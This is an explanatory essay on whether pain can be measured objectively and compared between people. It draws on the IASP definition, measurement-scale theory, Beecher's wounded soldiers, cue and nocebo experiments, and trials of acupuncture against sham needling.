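# Whether Pain Can Be Measured Objectively and Compared Between People

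## What pain is and what measuring it would mean

Pain is the unpleasant bodily experience that usually goes with injury, such as the sting of a burn or the ache of a bad tooth. It is one of the most common reasons for seeing a doctor. *Metric Anatomy of Pain* (Valero Quintero, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of adults worldwide who live with chronic pain at between 27% and 38%, depending on the definition. Pain is also hard to measure. A nurse can read a patient's temperature from a thermometer, but normally has to ask the patient to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a number measures anything, and whether one patient's 7 is comparable to another's.

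### The definition

Most researchers and clinicians use the definition of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which since 2020 has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". IASP adds six notes to the definition. It first states that pain is always a personal experience, which biological, psychological and social factors influence to varying degrees. It also distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of harmful stimuli, and states that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. In the other notes, it states that people learn the concept of pain through life, that a person's report of pain should be respected, that pain usually protects but can also do harm, and that a human or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

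The previous definition, from 1979, began in the same way but ended "or described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the task force dropped those words because they seemed to make language a condition of being in pain, which would exclude newborns and most animals. In a letter to the task force, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues objected more generally that the old wording confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how anyone can tell. The same confusion is easy to make about measurement, where people can move from "we cannot tell how bad the pain is" to "there is no fact about how bad it is".

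The 2020 revision also replaced "subjective" in the notes with "personal". Many people who commented on a draft feared that readers would take "subjective" to mean "not real". Of the 808 people who responded to the draft, 41.7% were satisfied with it and 41.5% were dissatisfied. The task force dropped two of its new wordings, "aversive" and "typically caused by".

In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue that the definition requires a connection with tissue damage and then allows exceptions. They have a point about conditions such as fibromyalgia, where doctors often find no damage to tissue or nerves and the pain fits the definition only through the word "resembling". The dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem, because both sides treat pain as an experience, and the state of the tissues is a poor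 proxy for it. Raja and colleagues note that in knee osteoarthritis, the damage visible on a scan often does not match the pain patients report.

### Nociception, intensity, unpleasantness, suffering

Anyone who wants to measure a person's pain first needs to define what they are measuring. IASP's *Pain Terms* (2011), a glossary for the field, defines nociception as the nervous system's encoding of noxious stimuli, which are stimuli that damage normal tissue or threaten to. Nociception can raise blood pressure or make a hand jerk away without any felt pain.

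Pain intensity is how strong the pain feels as a sensation, and unpleasantness is how bad it feels. Researchers often explain the difference to their subjects by comparing pain to the sound of a radio. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, the experimenters told a brain-damaged man called Roger, before each immersion of his hand, that intensity is like the loudness of the radio and unpleasantness is like how much the sound bothers him. He then rated the two on separate trials.

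Suffering is an even broader concept. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* treats it as an undesired state that is long or intense and involves the loss of something the person values. On this view, a person suffers only if they want the experience to stop.

An invented case shows how nociception, pain intensity, unpleasantness and suffering can vary separately. A woman has a knee operation under general anaesthetic. The scalpel causes a lot of nociception, and her blood pressure may rise, but she feels nothing. The next morning the knee hurts, and she rates the pain a 6. After the surgeon tells her that the repair has worked and the soreness comes from healing, the ache is just as strong but bothers her less. Two weeks later the ache is down to a 3, but she is suffering more than she was in hospital, because she has learned that the repair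 failed and that she will lose her job, and she lies awake worrying about it.

Some evidence suggests that patients distinguish pain from suffering. Body and colleagues, cited in the same paper on working adults, found that nearly a fifth of emergency patients who reported a high level of pain said they were not suffering. This may partly reflect how people use the word "suffering", but it is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a single rating. *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering* raises the opposite concern, that the extremely high pain ratings doctors often see may include suffering because nobody asked about it separately.

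### Two senses of "objective"

Saying that pain is not objective can mean either that it exists only when someone experiences it, unlike a mountain, or that claims about it are matters of opinion that other people cannot check. The philosopher John Searle's *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998) calls the first sense ontological (it concerns how a thing exists) and the second epistemic (it concerns what we can know). For example, the claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is epistemically objective, but the claim that he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion.

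Searle's next example is the pain in his own lower back. It exists only as he experiences it, so it is ontologically subjective, but it is a fact that he has it. Someone who denied this would be mistaken, unlike someone who prefers Rubens. So the subjectivity of pain doesn't mean there are no facts about it.

This only partly helps, because Searle's epistemic sense of "objective" covers both being independent of opinion and being open to verification, and a claim can meet the first condition without the second. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but nobody will ever check it. Pain could be like that for everyone except the person who has it, as some philosophers who think sensations are private believe. Searle would reply that nobody observes electrons or black holes either, yet physicists study them. That is fair, but physicists also have agreed ways of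 inferring quantities from what they observe, and whether something similar is possible for pain has to be determined case by case.

The other reason is that his example is about whether he has a pain at all. It could be a fact that his back hurts, and that it hurts more than yesterday, without there being any fact about whether it hurts exactly 1.3 times as much.

The fact that pain is an experience does not mean that a patient's judgment about it can never be corrected. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* (Djordjevic and Saab, 2024) compares pain with major depression, which also requires a conscious subject. A psychiatrist can still correct a patient's honest self-diagnosis of depression by looking at signs such as sleep and weight. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because outward signs are part of how psychiatrists define depression, and it is much less clear that they are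 part of what a toothache is.

### What the numbers could mean

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. It debated for seven years and could not agree. One member held that assigning numbers to the strength of sensations is meaningless until someone explains what adding two sensations would mean. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) answered that the committee had been arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed calling any rule-based assignment of numerals to things a measurement, and classifying measurements by how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

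On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order preserves all the information. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers also mean equal differences in the quantity, and only relabellings of the form ax + b, with a positive, preserve this. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in this way. The conversion doesn't preserve ratios (10 °C and 20 °C are 50 °F and 68 °F), so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so its values can only be multiplied by a positive constant, as when converting feet to inches.

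Suppose a patient rates her pain 2 on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday, and someone relabels the scale in three ways.

| Labels | Mon | Tue | Wed | Second rise ÷ first rise | Wed ÷ Tue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating, x | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| x²/10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2x + 10 | 14 | 18 | 26 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 10x | 20 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 2 |

In all four rows, Wednesday is the worst day and Monday the best. If her ratings show only the order of the days, the squared labels are as good as the originals, and "Wednesday was twice as bad as Tuesday" is no better supported than "four times as bad". Justifying "twice" requires a reason to reject every row except the first and the last.

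Having a zero that means no pain is not enough to make a pain scale a ratio scale, since the squared labels also run from 0 for no pain to 10 at the top. A ratio scale also needs a procedure for establishing that one ratio of pains equals another. Stevens thought he had such a procedure for loudness, where he had asked listeners to judge the ratios between pairs of tones, so he did not regard ratio scales of sensation as impossible in principle. Narens (1981) points out that anyone who assumes a scale type is making an empirical assumption about the thing measured.

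This matters when scores are averaged. Suppose a patient scores 5 on each of two days before treatment, then 1 and 8 on two days after it. Her average drops from 5 to 4.5, so the treatment seems to have helped a little. With the squared labels, which rank the days in the same order, her average rises from 2.5 to 3.25, so the treatment seems to have made her pain worse.

### How clinicians score pain

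Clinicians most often use the numerical rating scale, on which patients rate their pain as a whole number from 0 to 10. The visual analogue scale is a line, usually 100 millimetres long, with "no pain" at one end and something like "worst imaginable pain" at the other. The patient marks a point on the line, and the score is its distance from the "no pain" end. The top of this scale therefore depends on what each patient can imagine. Verbal scales range from "mild" to "unbearable", and children can choose from a row of six drawn faces.

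All of these are self-reports, and researchers routinely treat the results as more than a ranking. Valero Quintero and colleagues give the usual threshold for a worthwhile improvement on the 0 to 10 scale as 2 points or 30%. The 2-point threshold requires 2 points to be the same amount of pain anywhere on the scale, and the 30% threshold requires a ratio scale, on which a 6 is twice as much pain as a 3.

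The same review calls the visual analogue scale essentially linear, but Kersten, White and Tennant (2014) found in *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?* that it is not. They had 221 people with painful hips or knees mark the scale daily for a week, and treated the seven marks as seven items of one test. They then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that uses the pattern of answers to place each person on an underlying scale with equal units. Plotted against this converted scale, the marks did not form a straight line, as they would have if they were linear. In the middle of the scale, a 10-point fall in the raw score corresponded to a fall of about 4 points on the converted scale, while near the ends, small changes in the mark corresponded to large changes in pain.

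This evidence is limited because the equal units depend on the model being sound, and because the researchers left out 15 patients whose answers did not fit. An earlier study, which asked patients after surgery to mark the line again once their pain had halved, did find the scale roughly linear for mild to moderate pain. Even so, people who do arithmetic with the scores need to show that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in pain, and marking the line in millimetres is not enough to show this.

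Rating scales rest on a rule that the American nurse Margo McCaffery formulated in 1968. ONS Voice quotes her as saying that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is", and that it exists whenever and wherever the person says it does. McCaffery was fighting the undertreatment of pain, and her rule is good advice for a nurse deciding whether to believe a patient. It is much weaker as a theory of measurement, because a patient can sincerely report pain and still have little idea which number to give. Patients in earlier studies described marking the line as "sort of random" and "almost guesswork". Djordjevic and Saab complain that clinics and researchers still treat the score as certain. IASP seems to have shared some of this unease. In its 2019 draft it asked that a report of pain be "accepted as such and respected", but in the final note it asked only that the report be respected.

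### Three questions, and two kinds of comparison

Is there a fact about how bad a pain feels, beyond the fact that it is there? If so, can anyone measure it from outside, or at least check the number the patient gives? And can anyone compare it between people? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. There might be a definite fact that no instrument can measure, or an instrument might track changes in each person's pain but be useless for ranking two people.

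People may turn feelings into numbers differently, so it matters whether a comparison is within one person or between two. If Anna rates her pain 4 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday, Wednesday's pain was worse, as long as she gives worse pains higher numbers and her way of rating them didn't change overnight. But if Anna says 8 and Ben says 7, the numbers show whose pain is worse only if their ways of rating pain match.

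Giving each person a better pain scale would not make their ratings comparable. Suppose Anna and Ben each had a true ratio scale, so that each could correctly report that a pain had doubled. They would be like two people who measure rooms in their own paces. Each can find that the kitchen is twice as long as the hall, but if Anna's room is 8 of her paces long and Ben's is 7 of his, we can't tell whose is longer without measuring their strides. It is not obvious what we could measure to make the same conversion for pain.

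## Wounded soldiers who did not ask for morphine

Military surgeons knew long before the twentieth century that a severe wound does not always hurt. In 1816 the surgeon A. Copland Hutchinson wrote that the soldiers and sailors whose limbs he amputated all told him much the same thing, that they had barely noticed the wound until they tried to move the limb. According to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*, most war surgeons put this down to the men's "great excitement". These accounts were anecdotal, but the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher, who served with the US Army in Italy in 1943 and 1944, decided to question wounded men systematically.

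### The soldiers and the civilians

For *Pain in men wounded in battle* (1946), Beecher asked 215 wounded men whether they were in pain, how bad it was, and whether they wanted something for it. He took consecutive cases as far as he could. Each man had one of five kinds of severe wound: a large soft-tissue injury, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen. Each also had to be mentally clear and out of shock, so if a man arrived in shock, Beecher waited until it had passed.

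Within 12 hours of being wounded, 32% of the soldiers said they had no pain and 25% said they had only slight pain, according to Points, a blog on the history of drugs. Three-quarters did not ask for pain relief, although, as Bourke (2014) notes in *Pain Sensitivity*, being asked about it reminded them that they could have it. The site of the wound made a large difference. Nearly half of the men with abdominal wounds called their pain bad, compared with 12% of those with chest wounds and 7% of those with head wounds.

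Beecher's explanation was that the wound was good news for the soldier, because it took him from a place where he might die at any moment to a hospital. Beecher wrote that the soldier's "troubles are about over, or he thinks they are", while for a civilian a car crash is "the beginning of disaster".

In *Relationship of Significance of Wound to Pain Experienced* (1956), Beecher later compared the soldiers with 150 male civilians recovering from surgery, whose wounds generally involved less tissue damage. He found that 83% of the civilians wanted a narcotic, compared with 32% of the soldiers. The soldiers' figure was slightly higher than the quarter he reported in his first paper.

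### Other explanations for the gap

The difference is huge, but the two groups differed in more than what their wounds meant to them. Any of the five kinds of wound got a man away from the front, yet bad pain was about seven times as common with abdominal wounds as with head wounds. Bourke mentions a physical reason: blood and gut contents spill into the abdominal cavity and spread infection. If more of the civilians had abdominal wounds, more of them would have wanted morphine whatever the wound meant to them.

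Drugs and stress are also possible explanations. Medics gave morphine near the front, and severe stress can suppress pain through the body's own opioids. Beecher reported that his men had gone hours without morphine. He also noticed that a man who said his wound did not hurt would complain as loudly as anyone about a clumsy needle in his vein. This is good evidence that the men were not numb all over. It also counts against their hiding pain out of pride, since they would presumably have kept quiet about the needle too. But it doesn't rule out morphine, which dulls a steady ache better than a sharp jab, so a man with some still in his blood could be comfortable and still feel the needle. And if the stress of battle suppressed the pain, then the men's situation mattered, but what they thought about the wound may not have.

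Beecher's own figures show that wanting pain relief is not the same as being in pain. Only 57% of the men had no pain or slight pain, but 75% did not ask for relief. So at least 18% of the men, or about two in five of those with more than slight pain, did not ask for it. They may have feared the drug or thought that other men needed it more.

Pride can also change how much pain people put up with. Bourke describes an experiment at McGill University, published in 1960, in which researchers casually told Jewish women that Jews were worse than non-Jews at withstanding pain, and the women's tolerance rose sharply. Protestant women's tolerance did not change when they heard that Protestants did worse than non-Protestants, but it rose when they heard that Christians did worse than Jews. Something similar probably happened at times among soldiers lying next to each other, and civilians on a surgical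 ward, who expect a nurse to offer them something, were probably less reluctant to ask for pain relief.

So Beecher's comparison cannot show that meaning explains the gap, although that is a plausible guess. It is strong evidence that the size of a wound is a poor guide to how much it hurts. People can also feel severe pain without a wound. Bourke retells a Victorian story about a butcher who slipped while hanging up meat and caught his sleeve on the hook. The hook missed his arm, but he was pale, had almost no pulse, and cried out while people cut the sleeve away.

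### Changing the meaning and keeping the stimulus

A better test would give the same person the same stimulus more than once and change only what it seems to mean. Moseley and Arntz (2007) came close to this in *The context of a noxious stimulus affects the pain it evokes*. They held a rod at −20 °C against volunteers' hands for half a second and showed them a red or a blue cue. Red stood for hot, and so for more tissue damage, and blue stood for cold. On an 11-point scale, people rated the rod about 5.5 points hotter with the red cue, and the pain about 3 points more intense and about 3.5 points more unpleasant. Clinicians testing a treatment usually count a change of 2 points as worthwhile, so this is a large effect for a coloured cue.

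Moseley and Arntz also varied whether the cue came before the rod or together with it, and whether people looked at their hand. When the cue was red, seeing it before the rod made the pain about 1.1 points more unpleasant, and looking at the hand made it about 0.9 points more intense. Neither made a difference when the cue was blue. Warning and attention seem to make pain worse mainly when people have something to fear.

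The cue may have changed the ratings more than it changed the pain. Someone who thinks he has just touched something very hot may feel that a 3 would be a silly answer. Later studies have also mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none.

The closest recent experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan in advance. In *Red induces hyperalgesia and white induces hypoalgesia regardless of pain modality*, Wiercioch-Kuzianik, Brączyk and colleagues (2023) gave 71 people either electric shocks or heat, always at the same strength for a given person, after showing them one of eight colours. Participants rated both kinds of pain highest after red and lowest after white, but the difference between red and blue was barely statistically significant. This was not an exact replication, because nobody told the participants that red meant hot. Most (62%) guessed what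 the study was about, which is worrying, although the researchers found no sign that this affected the results.

In *Heat pain modulation with virtual water during a virtual hand illusion*, 36 people felt painful heat while looking at virtual water in red or blue light. Their average intensity rating was 52.5 with red and 43.9 with blue. On a scale of 100, that difference is less than a third of the one Moseley and Arntz found. The effect doesn't seem to come from redness alone. In *What Color is My Arm?*, people wearing virtual-reality headsets felt pain at a lower temperature when their virtual arm turned red than when it turned blue. They could take more heat when a spot next to the arm turned red than when the arm itself did, which made it look burnt or inflamed.

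Attempts to make people feel threatened have had mixed results. For *The influence of a manipulation of threat on experimentally-induced secondary hyperalgesia*, researchers tried to convince 26 adults that a stimulus might damage one of their forearms, using a method that had worked before. This time it did not change their pain, their anxiety or even how threatened they felt, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether threat increases pain. *Better safe than sorry?* tested the effect more directly. The researchers taught one group to associate a cue with threat and another to associate it with safety, and found no overall difference in pain intensity between them. The threat group gave higher ratings towards the end, but these differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

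The broadest evidence comes from research on nocebo effects, in which people feel worse because they expect to. *Moderators of nocebo effects in controlled experiments*, a meta-analysis of 105 experiments on pain and other symptoms with 5,017 participants, found a moderate average effect of half a standard deviation. *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, a study of heat pain in 104 volunteers, found that expecting more pain had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than the expectation of relief that produces placebo analgesia. Together, these studies make it very likely that people's beliefs about a stimulus change the pain they report, but probably by less than 3 points in most cases.

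### Cancer and childbirth

All of these experiments used brief, harmless pain, unlike the pain of a battlefield wound. In *Sensory-affective relationships among different types of clinical and experimental pain*, Price, Harkins and Baker (1987) had people mark one line for how intense their pain was and another for how unpleasant it was. Cancer patients and people with chronic pain marked unpleasantness higher than intensity, while women in labour and people exposed to pain in a laboratory marked intensity higher. Price and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a threat to health or life makes pain more unpleasant without necessarily making it stronger.

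This does not show that cancer pain is "more unpleasant than it is intense", because there is no reason to think the two lines share a unit. The reversal between the groups is harder to dismiss, since they all marked the same two lines. But cancer pain and labour pain differ in many ways besides what they mean to the person in pain, such as how long they last.

The result for the women in labour alone is more convincing. They rated their pain as considerably less unpleasant when they focused on the birth of the child than when they focused on the pain, but their intensity ratings did not fall in the same way. Thinking about the baby is partly a distraction, so this isn't a pure test of meaning either, but we might expect distraction alone to lower both ratings.

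This makes it hard to know what Beecher's soldiers meant by "slight". He asked about pain without separating its strength from its unpleasantness. Some of the men may have had a strong sensation that hardly bothered them, and others almost no sensation. Either is possible, because the cue in Moseley and Arntz's experiment changed ratings of both strength and unpleasantness.

### Beecher makes the report the measurement

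Beecher's badly wounded soldiers who wanted no morphine did not fit two assumptions made by earlier pain researchers. As Djordjevic (2023) explains in *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?*, those researchers had assumed that a given amount of nerve stimulation produces a given amount of pain, and that a given amount of pain requires a given dose of morphine. They had a unit, the dol, for relating the strength of a stimulus such as heat to the pain it caused.

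In *Prototype for the Quantitative Study of Subjective Responses* (1957), a review of 106 years of experiments, Beecher concluded that nobody had shown the pain threshold to be the same in different people, or even in one person at different times. He wrote that pain cannot be satisfactorily defined "except as every man defines it introspectively for himself". He thought that what a person feels already includes the mind's processing of the original sensation. He called this processing the "reaction component" and believed that painkillers work mainly on it.

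Djordjevic reads this as an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. For Beecher, pain is what people measure when they rate themselves. Djordjevic knows of no earlier researcher who had patients score their own pain on a scale. The main alternative at the time was to define pain by behaviour such as crying. Beecher rejected that and called refusing to rely on what patients say "a kind of nihilism".

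Beecher's approach worked well for testing drugs. He reported that he could measure a painkiller's strength to within 10%, as long as he tested it on patients with real illnesses and at doses where a small change has a large effect. But this doesn't require knowing how much any one patient hurts. If a researcher randomly assigns enough patients to each of two drugs, differences in how patients use words like "slight" should roughly cancel out.

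Djordjevic argues that the definition fails because Beecher never managed to say what a patient is measuring. Suppose a patient rates her pain as "seven". She can't read that number off the raw sensation, because a seven is a position between no pain and the worst pain imaginable, and she feels neither of those now. She also can't measure the sensation apart from her reaction to it, because, as Beecher admitted, she has already interpreted the sensation by the time she notices it. Beecher finally settled on the view that pain includes both the sensation and the mental reaction it sets off. Fear and anxiety can then be part of the pain, and nothing determines whether her seven covers the ache, the fear or both.

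Djordjevic adds an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could go on using the word in the same way even if the boxes held different things, or things that kept changing. So the word can't get its meaning from what is in the box. Similarly, if only the patient could know what her "seven" refers to, any number that seemed right to her would be right, so the scale wouldn't measure anything.

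This is a strong objection to treating McCaffery's rule, that pain is whatever the patient says it is, as a theory of measurement, but a weaker one to self-report in general. Rating a pain takes memory and imagination, but so does judging that today is colder than yesterday, and that judgment is still true or false. The beetle argument works against the view that patients cannot be wrong about their pain. Someone who accepts that they can be wrong can avoid the argument, but then has to explain how anyone could find out that a patient was wrong, and the explanation will probably have to mention things other people can observe.

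As a "rough first pass", Djordjevic suggests that people should apply the word "pain" to all and only the sensations that limit their ability to function. Other people can see this loss of function when someone limps or won't put weight on a leg. He therefore favours the Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale, a US military scale that takes account of how well patients can function.

The proposal has obvious counterexamples. Nausea and dizziness can stop a person from functioning but are not pains, and a mild headache may not stop a person from doing anything. Beecher's soldiers are a problem too, since a man with a broken thigh bone can't walk whether or not it hurts. Djordjevic would reply that how bad a wound feels depends on what the person expects to be able to do, which varies. That may explain why the soldier isn't upset about his leg, but it is less clear how it explains why the leg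 doesn't hurt.

### What follows from the soldiers

Bourke's lecture *What Is Pain?* uses Beecher's soldiers to illustrate the broader claim that "pain only exists in the act of evaluating it". That claim could easily lead someone to conclude that pain is not objective at all. The argument would be that the same injury can hurt a lot or hardly at all depending on the context, so the injury doesn't determine how much a person hurts, and therefore there is no fact about how much a person hurts.

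The first inference is fine. The second also assumes that only the injury could determine how much someone hurts, which none of these studies supports. Blood pressure also depends on context. Many people's rises when a doctor measures it because they are nervous, but they still have a particular blood pressure at that moment.

The argument's conclusion also contradicts its premise that context changes pain. If there were no fact about how much the cold rod hurt, the red cue could not have made it hurt more. And if the cue changed only the ratings, the experiment would not support the premise.

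Bourke may be right about evaluation, but whether someone is in pain would still be a matter of fact, as it is with Searle's backache. If seeing the wound as his way home keeps a soldier's leg from hurting, his pain depends on his own attitude, but a surgeon who says he must be in agony is wrong.

Beecher's comparison of soldiers with civilians is still less reliable than the experiment with the rod, because the two groups may have used words like "bad" differently. Moseley and Arntz avoided that problem by comparing ratings from the same volunteer.

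## Acupuncture and sham needles

Acupuncture is a treatment, originally Chinese, in which a practitioner pushes thin needles through the skin at chosen points, often into the muscle underneath. The needles are a noxious stimulus because they slightly damage tissue, but patients accept them and many don't find them unpleasant. Needling also relieves other pain, such as back pain, and fake needling relieves much of the same pain. Like Moseley and Arntz's coloured cues, these findings raise the question of whether the setting changes how much people hurt or only the number they give.

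### What the needle feels like

Acupuncturists usually want the patient to feel a sensation called de qi, which they produce by lifting, thrusting and twirling the needle. *Neuroinflammation-informed neuroimaging-transcriptomic signatures explaining acupuncture’s therapeutic effects in chronic insomnia* describes de qi as pain, heaviness, numbness, swelling or radiation, and treats it as a sign that the acupuncture is effective. In the trial described in *The altered hypothalamic network functional connectivity in diminished ovarian reserve*, acupuncturists adjust the depth of the needle until the patient feels de qi.

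Whether de qi is a kind of pain depends partly on how pain is defined. In *Acupuncture needle sensations associated with De Qi*, MacPherson and Asghar (2006) asked acupuncture experts to classify words for what patients feel during needling. The experts linked "aching", "heavy", "numb" and "tingling" with de qi, and "burning", "pricking" and "stinging" with ordinary pain at the needle. IASP defines pain as unpleasant, so an ache that the patient does not find unpleasant isn't pain under its definition.

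Most patients tolerate acupuncture. DeBar, Wellman and colleagues (2025), in *Acupuncture for Chronic Low Back Pain in Older Adults*, assigned 534 people aged 65 or over to acupuncture, and 82% of them went to at least eight sessions. Only 52 reported any minor side effect, most commonly pain or discomfort where the needle went in. The other 482 may still have felt something, because people report a side effect when they think something has gone wrong, and a patient who believes that an ache means the needle is working has no reason to report it. Researchers also classify these sensations inconsistently. *Acupuncture for Migraine Without Aura and Connection-Based Efficacy Prediction*, a trial with 120 patients, lists numbness as an adverse event, while the insomnia study lists it as part of de qi.

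Lee, Wallraven and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of the setting in *When pain is not only pain*. They gave 24 volunteers the same needle stimulation in a brain scanner, but told half of them that it was a treatment and the other half that it was a painful stimulus. The needle produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, in the volunteers who thought it was a treatment. This fits what acupuncture patients report, but it is weak evidence because each group had only 12 people, and activity in a reward region doesn't measure how unpleasant the needle felt.

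People can also feel de qi from a sham needle, which often has a blunt tip that slides back into the handle when the practitioner presses it against the skin. *A systematic review of sham acupuncture validation studies* includes a study of headache patients in which 84% of those who had real needles and 34% of those who had sham needles reported de qi. In the sham group, 88% thought the needle had gone through their skin. The review also includes a study of ten healthy volunteers in which every application hurt, real or sham. Pressure on the skin may cause some of what people feel from sham needles, so expectation may not explain all of it.

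### How much of the relief comes from sham needling

Researchers compare acupuncture with no acupuncture to find out whether it relieves pain. They also compare it with sham acupuncture, which imitates the treatment with shallow, misplaced or non-piercing needles, to find out whether the needles themselves matter. A trial with all three groups can show how much of the benefit sham acupuncture also provides and whether real acupuncture adds any more.

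*German acupuncture trials (GERAC) for chronic low back pain* (Haake, Muller and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 1,162 patients at 340 practices to real acupuncture, shallow needling away from the traditional points, or conventional treatment with drugs, physiotherapy and exercise. Six months later, 47.6% of the real acupuncture group had improved enough to count as responders, compared with 44.2% of the sham group and 27.4% of the conventional group. The difference of 3.4 percentage points between real and sham acupuncture was small enough to be due to chance.

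Sham needling did far better than standard medical care, but some of the gap may be due to disappointment in the conventional group. The patients had been in pain for eight years on average, so many had presumably tried the standard treatments already, and those who got them again knew they had missed out on the needles.

An American trial went further and used a toothpick instead of a needle for its simulated treatment. *A randomized trial comparing acupuncture, simulated acupuncture, and usual care* (2009) included 638 adults with chronic back pain. In the simulated treatment, an acupuncturist tapped and twisted the toothpick against the skin. After eight weeks, disability scores had fallen by 4.4 points with needles at individually chosen sites, 4.5 with needles at standard sites, 4.4 with the toothpick and 2.1 with usual care.

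These two trials suggest that the needles do nothing, but two trials can easily miss a small effect. Vickers, Vertosick and colleagues (2017), in *Acupuncture for Chronic Pain*, combined 39 trials with 20,827 patients. They obtained each patient's original data for most of the trials, so they could analyse those trials in the same way. They measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely patients' scores spread around the average. Acupuncture beat no acupuncture by about 0.5 standard deviations and sham by about 0.2, and both differences were much too consistent to be due to chance.

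Vickers and colleagues translate this into points on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that patients start with an average pain score of 60 and that the standard deviation is 25. Their scores at follow-up might then look like this:

| Group | Score at follow-up | Fall from 60 | Extra fall compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acupuncture | 43 | 17 | – |
| Sham acupuncture | 35 | 25 | 8 |
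| Real acupuncture | 30 | 30 | 5 |

The benefit of acupuncture is 13 points, of which 8 (62%) also occur with sham needling and 5 (38%) occur only with real acupuncture. The other 17 points are not a benefit of acupuncture. People tend to join a trial when their pain is worse than usual, so their pain would probably have eased anyway, and many in the no-acupuncture groups were having other treatment.

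Pain in the sham group fell by 25 points, but two-thirds of that fall would have happened without any needles. The remaining 8 points may not all be a placebo effect in the narrow sense, meaning relief that comes from the patient's beliefs or the setting, because shallow needling may itself affect the body. *Recent advances in acupuncture for pain relief* notes that in many studies sham acupuncture has relieved pain better than a placebo pill. This could mean that sham acupuncture is physically active, or that an hour with an acupuncturist has a stronger placebo effect than a pill.

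### The newer trials

The proportions in the table differ between trials. *Long-Term Effects of Individualized Acupuncture for Chronic Neck Pain* (2024), a Chinese trial led by Ling Zhao, divided 716 people between a waiting list, sham acupuncture, and real acupuncture at either more or less sensitive points. After four weeks, scores on a 100-point scale had fallen by 12.2 points with the more sensitive points, 6.1 with sham and 2.2 on the waiting list. Sham needling therefore accounted for about 4 points of the roughly 10-point benefit over the waiting list, and real acupuncture added another 6, roughly the reverse of the split above. The total benefit, 9.93 points, was just below the 10 points the researchers had set as the smallest difference that matters to patients. The less sensitive points did nearly as well as the more sensitive ones.

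The most impressive recent result is for sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from the lower back. In *Acupuncture versus sham acupuncture for chronic sciatica from herniated disk*, Tu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave 220 patients ten sessions of real or sham needling. Leg pain fell by 30.8 millimetres on the visual analogue scale with real needles and by 14.9 with sham, and the groups still differed by 10.8 millimetres a year later. The trial had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much of the 14.9 came from the sham treatment and how much would have happened anyway.

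DeBar and colleagues, by contrast, used no sham group. They randomly assigned 800 older Americans with back pain to usual care alone, usual care plus a standard course of acupuncture, or usual care plus a standard course and extra sessions. After six months, the acupuncture groups scored 1.0 to 1.5 points better than the usual-care group on a 24-point disability scale. The trial didn't need a sham group to test whether adding acupuncture to usual care helps, but DeBar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the needles from the effect of the attention patients received.

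*The efficacy of acupuncture for tension-type headache*, a meta-analysis, found no difference in pain between real and sham needling right after treatment or six weeks later, though only two trials contributed to that comparison.

### Believing in the treatment

If the setting produces much of the relief, patients' beliefs about their treatment should matter. *Is Acupuncture Analgesia an Expectancy Effect?* (Bausell, Lao and colleagues, 2005) tested this using two trials of acupuncture for pain after dental surgery. Patients who had real acupuncture did not report significantly less pain than those who had the placebo version. But patients who believed they'd had real acupuncture reported significantly less pain than those who believed they'd had the placebo, whichever they had received.

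The relief may have caused the belief, since a patient whose jaw has stopped hurting has a good reason to guess that the needles were real. Linde, Witt and colleagues (2007) partly avoided this problem in *The impact of patient expectations on outcomes in four randomized controlled trials of acupuncture*, which pooled 864 patients with chronic pain who had been asked about their beliefs before treatment. Those who expected more from the treatment had about twice the odds of improving by at least half, after adjustment for which treatment they got. Even so, optimistic patients may differ from pessimistic ones in other ways, such as how bad their condition is or how readily they report improvement.

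Changing expectations at random is a better test. Suarez-Almazor, Looney and colleagues (2010), in *A randomized controlled trial of acupuncture for osteoarthritis of the knee*, trained acupuncturists to tell some patients that the treatment would probably work for them and others that it might or might not. Real needles did no better than sham, but patients who heard the confident version reported slightly more relief on the main pain measure, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trial doesn't show how much belief matters overall, because patients who sign up for acupuncture probably already have some faith in it.

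### The case for the needles themselves

The gap of 0.2 standard deviations between real and sham acupuncture is about as large as the advantage of some common painkillers over placebo. Vickers and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the advantage of anti-inflammatory drugs at 0.23 standard deviations for arthritis of the knee, and another that puts it below 0.20 for chronic back pain. Anyone who dismisses acupuncture because it barely beats sham should dismiss these drugs for the same reason.

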